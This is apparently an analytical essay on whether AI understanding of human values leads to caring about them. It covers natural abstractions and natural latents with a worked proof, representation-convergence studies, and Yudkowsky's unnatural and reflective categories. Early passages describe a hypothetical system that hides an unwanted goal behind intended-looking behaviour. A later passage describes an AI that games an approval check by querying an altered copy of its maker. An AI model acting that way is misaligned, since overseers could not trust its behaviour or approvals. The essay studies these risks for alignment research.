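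A critic objected that training penalises whatever its designers choose to penalise. If half of the examples reward a system for doing the right thing, it is penalised as much for wrong preferences as for false beliefs. Training also corrects subtler mistakes as the system learns. For example, a system that has learned "don't lie" but not that it may lie to Nazis will be penalised in the cases where that exception applies.

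The reply to this was the example of a system that people train to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe, but whose actual goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It might believe that producing diamond is the best way to reach its own goal, perhaps because it has noticed that its programmers want diamond. It would then behave exactly like a system with the intended goal and earn the same rewards, so training would not favour either one. This shows that rewarding good behaviour can't rule out an unwanted goal, though it doesn't show that such a goal is likely.

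Whether it is likely may depend on which goals are simplest for the system to represent. One participant accepted that a better world model makes human values easier to specify, but pointed out that it makes every other goal easier to specify as well. Suppose, as a simplification, that training settles on some goal that fits the rewards, and that each extra bit of description halves a goal's chance of being the one. With invented figures:

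| World model | Bits to specify human values | Bits to specify an unwanted goal | How much likelier the unwanted goal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1,000 | 990 | 1,024 times |
| Rich | 30 | 20 | 1,024 times |

The richer world model would greatly help someone who could write a goal directly into the system, because 30 bits are much easier to get right than 1,000. It wouldn't change which goal training finds, because the gap between the two goals is still 10 bits. In reality the gap might shrink or grow as the model improves, and nobody in the discussion claimed to know which.

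Other participants doubted that we can separate predicting preferences from having them in a system like GPT-4. One of them asked how anyone could know that it only predicts what people want. Training changes how it behaves, often in the intended direction, and researchers knew too little about how it worked internally to say that nothing in it counted as wanting. This is a fair objection to the confident claim that language models don't care about anything, but we also know too little to say that they do.

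Another commenter was willing to grant that current models care about our preferences, but thought the difficulty was always to make powerful systems care *robustly*. A system that cared robustly would have no competing concern, such as the accuracy of its predictions. It would aim at what people want rather than at their approval, and would still do so when optimising much harder. GPT-4's good behaviour was weak evidence of such robustness, since nobody had yet put it in a position to optimise very hard.

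Some defenders of MIRI's view also thought that Barnett had set the standard too low, because answering ethical dilemmas as well as an ordinary person does not identify a concept that a superintelligence could safely maximise. Barnett thinks this standard is higher than the one in the original stories, since the wish about the burning building went wrong over judgements that any ordinary person could make. He seems right about the story, but ordinary judgement might still not be enough for a superintelligence, whose plans may be far stranger than throwing someone out of a building.

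### What Bostrom's book claimed

A similar argument broke out online in 2025 over the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). One writer claimed, as a correction to Bostrom, that even before AIs became superintelligent, they would probably understand what we mean by the goals we give them. The writer cited a passage in which an AI implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains because its final goal is to make us happy. A critic replied that the passage supports the opposite reading, because Bostrom writes in it that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant".

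The writer's defence was that Bostrom's AI understands happiness once it is superintelligent, but its programmers need a good representation of happiness earlier, when they specify the goal. If they had one then, they would use it. Bostrom expects them to specify the goal badly, so the writer concluded that he must have assumed they wouldn't have one.

The book supports part of this. Bostrom asks elsewhere how a programmer could give an AI the goal of promoting happiness. He notes that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so any definition would have to end in mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. He is clearly imagining that people would have to write the concept out by hand, and language models have since learned usable versions of such concepts from text. But none of the passages quoted in the dispute rules out a weaker AI that understands happiness.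 The writer had to infer that Bostrom ruled this out, and one objection was that he might have expected weaker AIs to understand happiness in a form that programmers couldn't use.

The passage about electrodes is a particularly poor example for the writer's purpose. In it, Bostrom sets aside the problem of representing happiness and supposes that the programmers have somehow given the AI the goal of making us happy. The AI still chooses the electrodes, because they produce a great deal of pleasure. A better concept of happiness might not have helped, since people want many other things too. The programmers needed to aim the AI at what they meant by the request. The AI may well understand what they meant, but it has no reason to act on that understanding except where doing so serves its own goal.

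The writer later narrowed the claim to one that is easier to defend: high-quality representations of concepts like happiness can be available before anyone has to set a superintelligent system's goal. The writer denied that alignment would therefore happen by default, and expected bad results from simply training a system to score well against such a representation. On this account, a problem that nobody knew how to approach even in principle has become merely tricky.

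### What early understanding makes easier

The clearest benefit of a system having a model of human values is that people have to explain much less to it. Soares describes a system that learns its operators' values by asking questions. It might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation, and ask whether happy-looking things need to have brains only after its operators had lost interest. He suggested that a system with a refined enough model of people could work out for itself that they care more about the brains than the wind. Language models can now routinely make that kind of judgement. Soares thought the remaining difficulty would be getting the system to use the information in exactly the right way.

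A model that understands people can also help them supervise other systems. A commenter on Herd's essay suggested asking a question-answering AI with no goals of its own to look at another system's plan and say whether it was illegal or would harm anyone. The reply was that this would probably work, but it would be hard to persuade the whole world to build such a system instead of AIs that act for themselves. In the discussion of Barnett's essay, someone else proposed making systems do their reasoning in written language, so that people could read it. Both ideas become more practical when AI understands language well, and neither requires the AI to care about human values. But the AI's answers or written reasoning must be honest, which understanding people doesn't guarantee.

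Early understanding also makes it possible to build an AI's motives out of concepts that resemble ours. How much this is worth depends on how safe an AI with very different motives could be. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith compares such an AI to an image classifier, which can misread altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person but may still be reliable enough for real use. He thinks AIs with alien motives might be reliable enough too. But he considers it extremely dangerous to depend on such motives to keep smarter-than-human AIs from seeking power over people. If developers had to try it with early generations of AI, he would want them to move quickly to a different approach.

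If Carlsmith is right about the danger, it is an advantage for a system to have human-like concepts before its motives form, because training could then attach its motives to those concepts. That wasn't possible for Bensinger's seed. But training could also attach the motives to human approval, or to something else that earned the same rewards, even though the system would understand the difference.

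## What makes a category tight

Training can attach a system's motives only to concepts that the system has. If nearly every capable learner drew the boundary of "human values" in the same place, engineers could expect to find the concept even in a system they knew little about. If learners drew it in different places, a system's concept might match the engineers' concept on every example they checked and still differ in cases that mattered later. Wentworth has spent years on the more general question of which concepts we should expect different learners to share.

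### What reaches distant things

The exact positions of an oak's molecules make no difference to someone across the street, because random movements of the air wipe out any trace of them on the way. That person can still see that it is a large tree, with leaves of a certain shape, leaning a little to the left. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarises everything about a thing that is relevant to anything far away, and if the summary doesn't depend much on what exactly counts as far away.

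Because so little information travels far, learners with quite different goals have to use the same small amount of it. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review and critique of the idea, illustrates this with a mouse running away from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction, but gains nothing by tracking each of the cat's hairs. A dog chasing the cat, or an owner calling it in for dinner, would need the same two facts.

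In a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth divided the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims: many kinds of mind converge on similar abstractions, people mostly use these same abstractions, and the abstractions come from information that is relevant at a distance. He used billiards to show how quickly detail disappears. Each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's direction, so an error of a millionth of a degree grows to a whole degree in about twenty collisions. By contrast, six numbers specify a closed water bottle's position and orientation, although it contains trillions of trillions of particles.

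The hypothesis would also help explain how babies learn words. Nine squares, each black or white, can form 512 different pictures, and the number of ways to sort those pictures into "apple" and "not apple" has 155 digits. A learner with no preference among these ways would need labels for all 512 pictures. Real images are far larger, yet a baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples. Wentworth concludes that babies must treat some categories as much more likely than others before they hear the words.

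That preference may come partly from the learner. One alignment researcher replied to Wentworth that natural abstractions come from both the world and a learner's built-in assumptions, for example that patterns recur and that their parts lie close together. The researcher also thought naturalness was a matter of degree. We can form the concept "head or thumb but no other body part", but it is about the last one that would occur to us when looking at a person.

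### Two conditions for a natural latent

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell later made the idea more exact in *Natural Latents* (2025). They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain those predictions with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew his could work out hers.

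Each learner's latent has to account for everything that links the two parts. Once we know its value, learning about one part tells us nothing more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) · P(X₂ | M).

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition *mediation*, and they call M a mediator. Their other condition is *redundancy*. A latent R is redundant if either part alone is enough to work it out:

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

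The colour of a bicycle, for instance, is redundant across small patches of a photograph, as long as each patch shows some of the paint. A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes very close to doing so. We can tell the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the motions of the molecules in one chunk tell us almost nothing about those in a distant one.

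When there are many parts, a looser form of redundancy requires only that the latent can still be worked out without any one of them. For example, any 999 of 1,000 rolls of a die give nearly the same estimate of its bias. With two parts, leaving one out means using the other alone, so the looser and stricter forms are the same.

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. For two parts and a discrete latent, we can prove it in four steps.

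1. Suppose we know the value of the mediator M. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent.
2. Anything calculated from X₁ alone is then independent of anything calculated from X₂ alone. So f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent.
3. By redundancy, both calculations always give R. Let p be the probability that R has some particular value. This is also the probability that both calculations give that value, which by independence is p × p. Therefore p = p².
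4. Only 0 and 1 are equal to their own squares. Every possible value of R is therefore either certain or impossible once we know M, which means that M fixes R.

Intuitively, both parts contain the information in R, and the only route by which they could share it runs through M.

Suppose that Alice's latent is natural. Because it is redundant and Bob's latent is a mediator, his latent determines hers, whatever else his model contains. If his latent is natural too, hers also determines his, and the two carry exactly the same information. This is a precise sense in which a category can be tight, since two learners must agree about it even if they describe the world very differently.

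No weaker condition would guarantee that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. Bob could use all of X₁ as his latent, which is allowed because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's latent would then be a function of Bob's only if X₁ alone determined it. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ alone must determine Alice's latent too.

### A thousand tosses of a coin

Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 tosses and X₂ the last 500. The coin's bias is the share of heads it would give in the long run. If we don't know the bias, we can learn a lot about X₂ from X₁. For example, if X₁ has 300 heads, we should expect about 300 in X₂. If we know the bias, we learn nothing more about X₂ from X₁, so the bias is a mediator.

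It is also approximately redundant. An estimate of a bias *p* from *n* tosses has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a bias near 0.5 and 500 tosses, that is √(0.25/500), or about 0.022. Either half is therefore enough to estimate the bias closely, and the two estimates usually differ by no more than a few hundredths.

We can compare the bias with two other latents that someone might use.

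| Latent | Does it make the halves independent? | Can we work it out from either half? |
|---|---|---|
| The full record of the first 500 tosses | Yes | No, because the last 500 don't reveal their order |
| Whether the coin favours heads | No, because it may favour them slightly or heavily | Yes, unless the bias is very close to 0.5 |
| The bias | Yes | Yes, to within about 0.022 |

As the theorem implies, someone who has either the bias or the record of the first half can nearly always say which side the coin favours. Few real latents satisfy the theorem's conditions exactly, but Wentworth and Lorell prove that small errors in the conditions lead to only small errors in the result. In their example, a coin is tossed in two batches of 1,000, and every bias is equally likely at the start. Given one batch, the average uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other is 0.058 bits,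 compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

Redundancy also requires plenty of data. With ten tosses, each half would give the bias only to within about 0.22, so a coin that looked fair in one half could easily look heavily bent in the other.

### Two halves of a person's life

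A person's values have no obvious equivalent of the two halves, so here are three possible divisions for Ruth, the retired nurse who wanted to help sick children.

| One half | The other half | What both halves might reveal | What one half might fail to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her working life | Her retirement | Her concern for sick children | How much she likes a slow morning, if her shifts never allowed one |
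| What she says | What she does | Her love for her daughter | Her taste in food, if she praises salad and buys pies |
| Everyday choices | Choices in a disaster | Her wish to avoid pain | Whether she would risk her life for a stranger |

Some of these gaps would close with more data, but the one about food might not. The two halves of a coin's record both estimate the same number, and the estimates become less noisy with more tosses. Wentworth told AXRP that he is extremely sceptical when people name kale salad as their favourite food, because the answer may reflect how they want to appear. For the rest of her life, Ruth could say she prefers one food and eat another. Someone would then have to decide whether her words or her meals count as evidence of what she values.

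In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth observes that a person can value the happiness of people their choices will never affect. Even a complete record of those choices could not show how much the person values that happiness.

Mediation is difficult too. Ruth may be careful with money both at work and in retirement because she values security, because she has never had much money, or because her mother taught her to save. For the halves to be independent given a latent, the latent would have to include her beliefs, habits, temperament and income. It would summarize everything lasting about Ruth, and her values would be only one part. The theorem would apply to the whole summary and gives no reason to think another learner would separate out the same part.

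We could also divide humanity instead of one life. Splitting eight billion people at random would make any average look redundant, because the two halves would match almost exactly on shoe size as well as on dislike of pain and care for their children. If we put different cultures in different halves, both would probably still show a dislike of pain, but they might differ on the proper way to treat elders or strangers.

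### The things people value, and the values themselves

The difficulties are much smaller if we ask only about the things people value. Children, trees and warm houses are inputs to Ruth's values, which determine how much each matters to her. The claim that human values are themselves a natural abstraction is much stronger than the claim that these inputs are.

In 2020, Wentworth gave about a 70% chance to a simple embedding of human values, without clearly separating the values from their inputs. He later admitted that the essay had explained this distinction badly. He said he had meant the inputs, together with the natural abstraction hypothesis itself, and would now give this at least 85%. He was less certain about human values themselves, and on another occasion called himself agnostic. His main reason for doubt is that values can differ widely between distant cultures.

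Someone who discussed this with him pointed out that such differences can even support the claim about inputs. People from two cultures may disagree about why liberty matters and how much safety to give up for it, but they need roughly the same concept of liberty to have that argument. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because European empires influenced most of the world's cultures and all human brains are built alike.

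Wentworth said in the interview that knowing the inputs would narrow the search enormously, because nobody would have to consider every possible way of valuing arrangements of quantum fields. But there would still be a lot to work out. If Ruth cares about just twenty things, they can be ranked in about 2.4 quintillion orders, so picking out her order takes about 61 bits of information. We would also need to know how much more she cares about one thing than the next, and how that changes when she already has plenty of one of them.

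The stronger claim also has two readings, which another participant in these discussions distinguished by comparing a sphere with the shape of a human body. Most alien civilisations would probably have a concept of a sphere before they met us. None would be likely to think of the exact shape of a human body, but any that dealt with people regularly would soon have a shorthand for it. Human values are surely more like the body. An AI that lives among people may therefore form the concept, but this is no reason to expect it to arrive at human values when it forms its own goals.

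Wentworth guessed that niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural abstractions than "human values", though he wasn't very confident. He also accepted that the human versions might be natural only in a world where most minds are human.

### Ghosts and the pointers problem

The claim about inputs is meant to answer the pointers problem. Wentworth introduces the problem with an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures from possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. Most of the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world like any other. When the AI includes a news photograph of mass graves, the person ranks the world low, and the AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

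To aim at what is really happening rather than at a person's impression of it, the AI needs terms to describe what is happening, and the person's values use the terms of that person's own model. An AI that adopts that model inherits the person's mistakes and predicts badly, but the AI's own model may have no variable that corresponds to what the person cares about. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't help much, because some actions won't fit into their models either. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which a thinker from before modern science might have had no way to represent.

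Ghosts are the extreme case. A man might leave out food every evening for his father's ghost. He wants the ghost to be content, and he would be upset to learn that someone was only making him believe it was. If there are no ghosts, an AI can't give him what he wants, and it is unclear what the next best thing would be.

Natural latents suggest a way to tell which categories are tight. If "tree" is a natural latent over two parts of a forest, then any AI that makes the same predictions about those parts, and fully explains the link between them, must have latents from which "tree" can be worked out, though its model may be very strange in other ways. No two parts of the world are connected because of "the father's ghost". But the man's beliefs about the ghost do link what he says to what he does with the food. An AI could easily form a variable for the belief and then look after that, which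 isn't what he asked for.

Much of what people value falls into categories looser than "tree" but tighter than "ghost". How happy a person says they are, how well they sleep and how much they want company usually agree, but not always, so "happiness" may stand for one thing or for several that tend to occur together. Wentworth suggested that if people who use a word keep confusing one another, that is a sign the word has no natural abstraction behind it. Whales resemble fish in shape and other mammals in their genes, and people once counted them as fish, but "whale" passes this test because people can still tell which animal they are talking about.

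The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to agree in their predictions about the two parts. A superintelligent system would often predict better than the people it was trying to serve, but it would need to agree with them only about the parts in question. Such agreement is plausible for trees, but less so for whatever makes Ruth happy, which the system might know much better than she does.

### Values as a heap of heuristics

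Wentworth argues that human values can be a natural abstraction even if, as critics often object, they are a heap of drives, such as jealousy and delight in babies, that evolution accumulated haphazardly. He compares them to trees, which he describes as "organic spaghetti code" because evolution assembled their chemistry just as haphazardly. "Tree" is still a natural abstraction, because the concept summarises whatever we can learn about other trees from studying one. He expects people to have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns.

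This is a good reply to the objection as stated. Redundancy depends on whether many copies share the same features, and a messy history doesn't prevent that. If a catastrophe destroyed everything on Earth except one oak, most of the oak's genetic sequence would no longer predict anything far away. In a world full of oaks, the same sequence tells us a great deal about every other oak, and a learner could recover most of it from any one of them.

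But the oak example also shows how little the reply establishes. A genetic sequence is far too long for anyone to hold in mind. Human values could be natural in the same way, shared by nearly everyone and recoverable from many sources, yet take millions of bits to write down. A superintelligent system could learn all those bits, but their number would be a serious obstacle for engineers hoping to find one direction in its activations and check that it was the right one.

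The comparison with branching also assumes that a person's values separate cleanly from the rest of the person. We can see where a tree's branches fork while ignoring its chemistry, but it is much harder to separate Ruth's kindness from her fear of looking mean.

### Gaps in the theory

Chan, Lang and Jenner thought the natural abstraction hypothesis was important and partly plausible, but warned readers not to treat Wentworth's theorems as strong evidence for it. Their critique appeared two and a half years before *Natural Latents*, which answers some of it.

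One complaint was that the theorems dealt with infinite distances. An early result, the telephone theorem, considers information passed along an endless chain and shows that only perfectly preserved information survives. But most useful concepts apply over limited distances. For example, how fast a gear is turning matters to someone standing beside it but not to someone in another galaxy. The later work addresses this complaint fairly well, since natural latents don't need an infinite chain and the new theorem allows for errors.

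Another complaint was that no theorem showed that different learners would arrive at the same concepts. That is still largely true. Wentworth and Lorell show when a concept *could* be translated, and they note that a natural latent doesn't always exist. They give an informal reason to expect learners to use a natural latent when one exists. Any other mediator must contain at least as much information, so a natural latent is the most economical way to predict one part of the world from another.

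The theorems also ignore how a system stores its information, so *Natural Latents* guarantees that a translation exists but not that anyone could calculate it. The product of two huge prime numbers determines both primes, but nobody may be able to find them from it in practice. Similarly, a superintelligent system's latents might determine "tree" in a way that no engineer could ever work out. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap and said in 2023 that it was the main thing he was working on.

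The result can also depend on how we divide the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always near each other on a line, either both around +3 or both around −3. If we describe them by their two positions, either position reveals which side they are on. If we describe them by their midpoint and the distance between them, only the midpoint reveals the side, so the redundancy is gone. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth replied that influences in our universe travel from place to place, which strongly favours dividing it into neighbouring patches of space and time. Chan, Lang and Jenner were not persuaded that this would always settle the matter. Wentworth's argument also helps less with Ruth's values, because "what she says" and "what she does" aren't neighbouring patches of space and time.

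The complaint most relevant to human values is that the mathematics describes all of a system's redundant information without dividing it into separate concepts. A gear's speed and temperature are both redundant across its parts, but so is "three times the speed plus twice the temperature". Nothing in the theory picked out speed and temperature as the natural pair. If human values are one part of a larger summary of people, as Wentworth proposes, we need a way to divide that summary into concepts to say which part is human values.

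Finally, there had been no major experiments, although Wentworth had started developing the theory to test the hypothesis. He answered that he had run some small checks on image networks and was trying to get the right theory quickly rather than produce a defensible proof.

### Whether networks learn the same concepts

Other researchers have done much more testing by comparing networks directly. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe the evidence up to 2023 as mixed. Separately trained image networks often learn similar features and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But some features appear in one network but not another, and different training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently to new tasks. In one study, small networks that learned an algebraic operation developed different representations even when they had the same design and received the data in the same order.

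In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*: as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) gives two possible reasons. Standard training methods tend to find simple representations, of which there are few. A network that must perform many tasks also has fewer workable representations than one that performs a single task. Both reasons would apply strongly to a superintelligent system. The same paper concludes, more cautiously, that models trained for similar tasks sometimes show some kind of convergence.

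Part of the disagreement is about measurement. A larger network has more ways to resemble another by chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a similar challenge from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026), and suggests that some of the reported agreement may come from accidental correlations rather than a shared reality. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) mentions a result in which agreement about the overall arrangement of concepts largely disappears, but agreement about each item's nearest neighbours persists. Two networks might then both place "oak" beside "birch" but disagree about how trees as a whole relate to furniture.

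*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) is more favourable. It reports that vision and language models represent relations between items similarly, on both large and small scales. This similarity remains after a correction for chance and generally grows with a model's capacity, but it is much weaker under stricter tests of whether the distances match. The networks seem to connect items in the same way but space them differently. That might be enough for finding a familiar concept in an unfamiliar network, but it would be less reassuring for someone who needed the concept's exact boundary.

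The least favourable evidence comes from *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. It finds that the models agree mainly in the layers that process the input, and agree most on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. On a common similarity score from 0 to 1, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. The paper takes this to mean that learning makes models differ, and that the remaining similarity comes from their shared design and data.

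The scores show clearly that similarity doesn't prove shared concepts, since untrained models have learned none. They are weaker evidence that trained models have different concepts. Untrained networks of similar design may process any input in much the same crude way, and two networks could become less similar during training even as both learn what a tree is.

*Convergence Without Understanding* compares its findings with mammal brains. Many species have similar cells for detecting edges early in the visual system, because edges are common in everything they look at. The brain areas that plan and make decisions differ much more between species. This resembles the gap between the things people value and the values themselves. A cat and a mouse, for example, can both represent the same hole in a skirting board but want very different things to happen there.

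## Whether the boundary of what is valuable depends on who draws it

Yudkowsky has argued since 2008 that the boundaries of many categories people care about depend partly on what people want, so a learner that wants something else may draw them in another place. By contrast, a cat and a mouse agree about where the mouse's hole is, even though they want different things to happen there.

### Smiling faces of the wrong kind

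Yudkowsky developed this argument in a dispute with Bill Hibbard, who planned to have machines learn to recognise happiness. That plan led Soares to imagine the mechanical dolls, but it was more careful than simply counting smiles. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted machines to love people as a mother loves her children, valuing each one. He warned that a machine told to maximise average happiness might be rewarded for causing the deaths of unhappy people. He also suggested that machines could learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and use those predictions as values.

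Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would end up filling the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control a galaxy, yet too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is easy, since any program can check whether two photographs have the same pixels, but deciding which of them belongs in a category is a separate problem. In the discussion under the essay, he gave the example of someone with burns over half their face. A superintelligence would notice at once that this person's smile is unusual, but that wouldn't determine whether it counts as a smile.

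The examples used in training don't settle it either. This table simplifies one of his illustrations.

| Item | Label given in training | Rule A: smiles on human faces | Rule B: anything shaped like a smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three photographs of people smiling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Photographs of frowns, cats, a boat and a car | No | No | No |
| A new photograph of someone smiling | None | Yes | Yes |
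| A molecular smiley face | None | No | Yes |
| A galaxy | None | No | No |

Both rules fit every labelled example. A system could learn either one, depending on how it generalises, but the correct one depends on what the people who chose the labels wanted.

Yudkowsky also tells a story, which he could never trace to a source, about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that a network the size of a galaxy could have made the same mistake, because nothing in the photographs showed that it was a mistake.

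A second problem with Hibbard's plan, unrelated to boundaries, is that smiles are only a proxy for happiness, a measurable stand-in that matches it in ordinary cases. Even a machine that learned exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles might fix everyone's face in a permanent smile.

Part of the essay has held up poorly since 2008. Yudkowsky compared Hibbard's plan to training a network on winning and losing chess games and expecting it to play well. Some sixteen years later, readers of the essay pointed out that networks trained on chess games now play chess, and that the leading chess program uses a network trained on positions. One of them asked a language model about the molecular smiley faces, and it gave the sensible answer.

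This is good evidence that trained networks generalise more like people than the essay suggested. If a network's design and training strongly favour some rules over others, counting the rules that fit a set of examples is a poor guide to which one it will learn. But a defender of the essay replied that a system whose only goal was high ratings from people would have given the same answer. The answer shows that the model can classify a strange case as people would, at least when people are sure how to classify it. Yudkowsky's companion essay is about a case where people are unsure.

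### Two poisons and a patient

In *Unnatural Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines two poisons. One destroys a kidney. The other destroys most of the brain but leaves enough to keep the body breathing, as long as a hospital provides food. Both destroy an organ, but most people would call only the second fatal. Yudkowsky says we draw the line there because we care much more about brains than about kidneys.

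The example is weaker than it looks, because a learner trained only to predict would have a strong reason to put the two poisons in different groups. Someone who has lost a kidney can still talk, walk and remember her daughter's birthday, which someone who has lost most of her brain cannot do. The learner has less reason to classify the second victim as dead rather than severely injured, and that classification depends partly on what we care about.

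Yudkowsky calls a category *unnatural* if its boundary depends sensitively on what the person drawing it values. He thinks most things people value for their own sake turn out to be unnatural categories sooner or later. For example, whether the pleasure from Bostrom's electrodes would count as "true happiness" depends largely on whether we think it would be worth having.

His hard case is Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose heart attack in 1990 left her in a persistent vegetative state, awake at times but unresponsive. Yong (2011) recounts in *Deader than dead* that her husband wanted to end her life support, her parents wanted to continue it, and they fought over it in court for years. Her doctors removed her feeding tube at her husband's request, and she died thirteen days later, in March 2005. According to *A matter of life and death* (2005), some people, probably including her parents,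 would say she was murdered.

A DNA test would show that the patient was human, and a brain scan would show how badly her brain was damaged. But neither would settle whether the doctors killed a living person or she had died long before, unless people had already agreed which facts matter. Ordinary usage doesn't settle it either, because people don't use "dead" only to describe the state of a body. Yong's article describes the finding that people regard patients in vegetative states as more dead than corpses.

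More data from before a new kind of case arose wouldn't help a learner classify it either. Yudkowsky imagines showing an AI many living and dead people from ancient Greece, all correctly labelled. Nobody in ancient Greece went on breathing for years with a ruined brain, so whoever supplied the labels would never have had to consider whether such a person was alive. The labels would therefore not reflect considerations that matter only in such cases, and even a clever learner couldn't infer them from the labels.

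The same difficulty arises with things much simpler than human life, such as paperclips. Most of us can easily tell what counts as a paperclip, because we can check whether a doubtful object holds papers together. But suppose someone valued paperclips for their own sake and wanted an AI to fill the universe with them. It might never have occurred to this person that a paperclip could be the size of a molecule. After much agonising, they might decide that such things weren't real paperclips, but the AI would already have made trillions of them.

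Yudkowsky objects that having the AI ask its maker to approve doubtful cases would not avoid the problem, because "ask", "me" and "say yes" need boundaries too. The AI might think it had asked its maker even if it put the question to a slightly altered copy of the maker, or phrased it in a way that ensured a yes.

One reader explained why we rarely notice in conversation that our boundaries differ. Two people who draw the boundary of "chair" slightly differently will still pick out the same objects in the room, and they can adjust the word when the furniture changes. Someone who sets a goal has to convey the boundary itself, because the goal will be applied to things that don't exist yet.

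### Concepts that refer back to their user

In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI's thoughts would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth's best guess was that the two disagree mainly because Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. He put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10–20%, and thought that in that case nearly every technical approach to alignment would fail, because people couldn't translate their concepts faithfully into the AI's terms.

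Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than his earlier statement. He expects an AI's concepts to differ from ours by different amounts, depending on what they are about:

- *The predictive side of nature.* He expects noticeable agreement here, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons.
- *Actions and what things can be used for.* He expects the concepts to match less and less. A system without hands, for example, may have little use for our idea of a handle.
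- *Reflective concepts.* He expects much larger differences, and sometimes no matching concept at all.

A reflective concept is one whose boundary depends on the inner workings of the mind that uses it as well as on facts about the environment. Yudkowsky says that corrigibility and human values are both heavily reflective. (Corrigibility is the disposition of an AI to accept correction and shutdown by its overseers.)

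Whether x is an electron depends only on x, so we can write the concept as C(x). A reflective concept also depends on m, the mind doing the classifying, so we write it as C(x, m). People usually leave m out because they assume their own, much as nobody says whose left they mean when everyone is facing the same way.

The boundary of the concept "electron" clearly doesn't depend on who draws it. A physicist and a machine that measure a particle's charge and mass will get the same numbers, whatever their goals.

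"Easy to understand" is Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept. Ruth, the retired nurse, can read a patient's chart at a glance but may need an hour for a page of tax law, and an accountant would find the opposite. A machine might read both in the same fraction of a second. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might have nothing like effort, and so no general idea of easiness. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. He admits that "easy to understand" could be general enough for an AI to have an equivalent. That seems likely, because any system with limited computation has to decide how much to use on each problem. But "easy for me" would still cover very different things for the AI and for Ruth.

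One participant listed "marriage", along with "apple" and "gluon", as an example of a concept that is *not* reflective. Another objected that after a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest might say the couple had never been married, while other people would say they had. People have also disagreed about whether two men can marry each other.

Both participants have a point. Which rules a person applies depends on the person, but the rules themselves are public. Once an outsider has chosen French law or the rules of the Catholic Church, they can look up whether a couple was married under those rules without knowing how anyone's mind works. But to judge whether something is "easy to understand", the outsider has to choose a person and then find out how that person's mind works.

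Human values are less uniform than Yudkowsky's remark suggests. One commenter defended him by pointing out that people care a great deal about their own emotions and about having some control over their future, both of which refer back to the person. A robot trying to minimise blue in the universe would have no such concerns, unless it was blue itself. But people also value children and warm houses, which a learner could identify with much less knowledge of the human mind.

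Another commenter asked whether the argument would also wrongly imply that people can't help each other. No two brains are identical, so "be helpful" must mean slightly different things to any two people, yet people mostly manage to help each other. The reply was that human brains share roughly the same design, so people differ from each other much less than an AI would differ from all of them. This makes the problem a matter of degree, so Yudkowsky's argument also needs the premise that AIs differ from people enough to do serious damage. Nobody in the discussion offered a way to measure that difference.

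Yudkowsky also guessed that he and Wentworth disagreed mostly on a separate question, whether training could reliably point an AI at a good match for the intended concept, even if the AI had one. Yudkowsky doubted that it could, and Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect training of that sort to do so either.

### What a good predictor of people has to track

The main reply to Yudkowsky is that, although human values depend on human internals, human behaviour does too, so a system that predicts people has to account for those internals. Ruth is part of the AI's environment, so C(x, Ruth) is a fact about the outside world, like the charge of an electron, though far more complicated.

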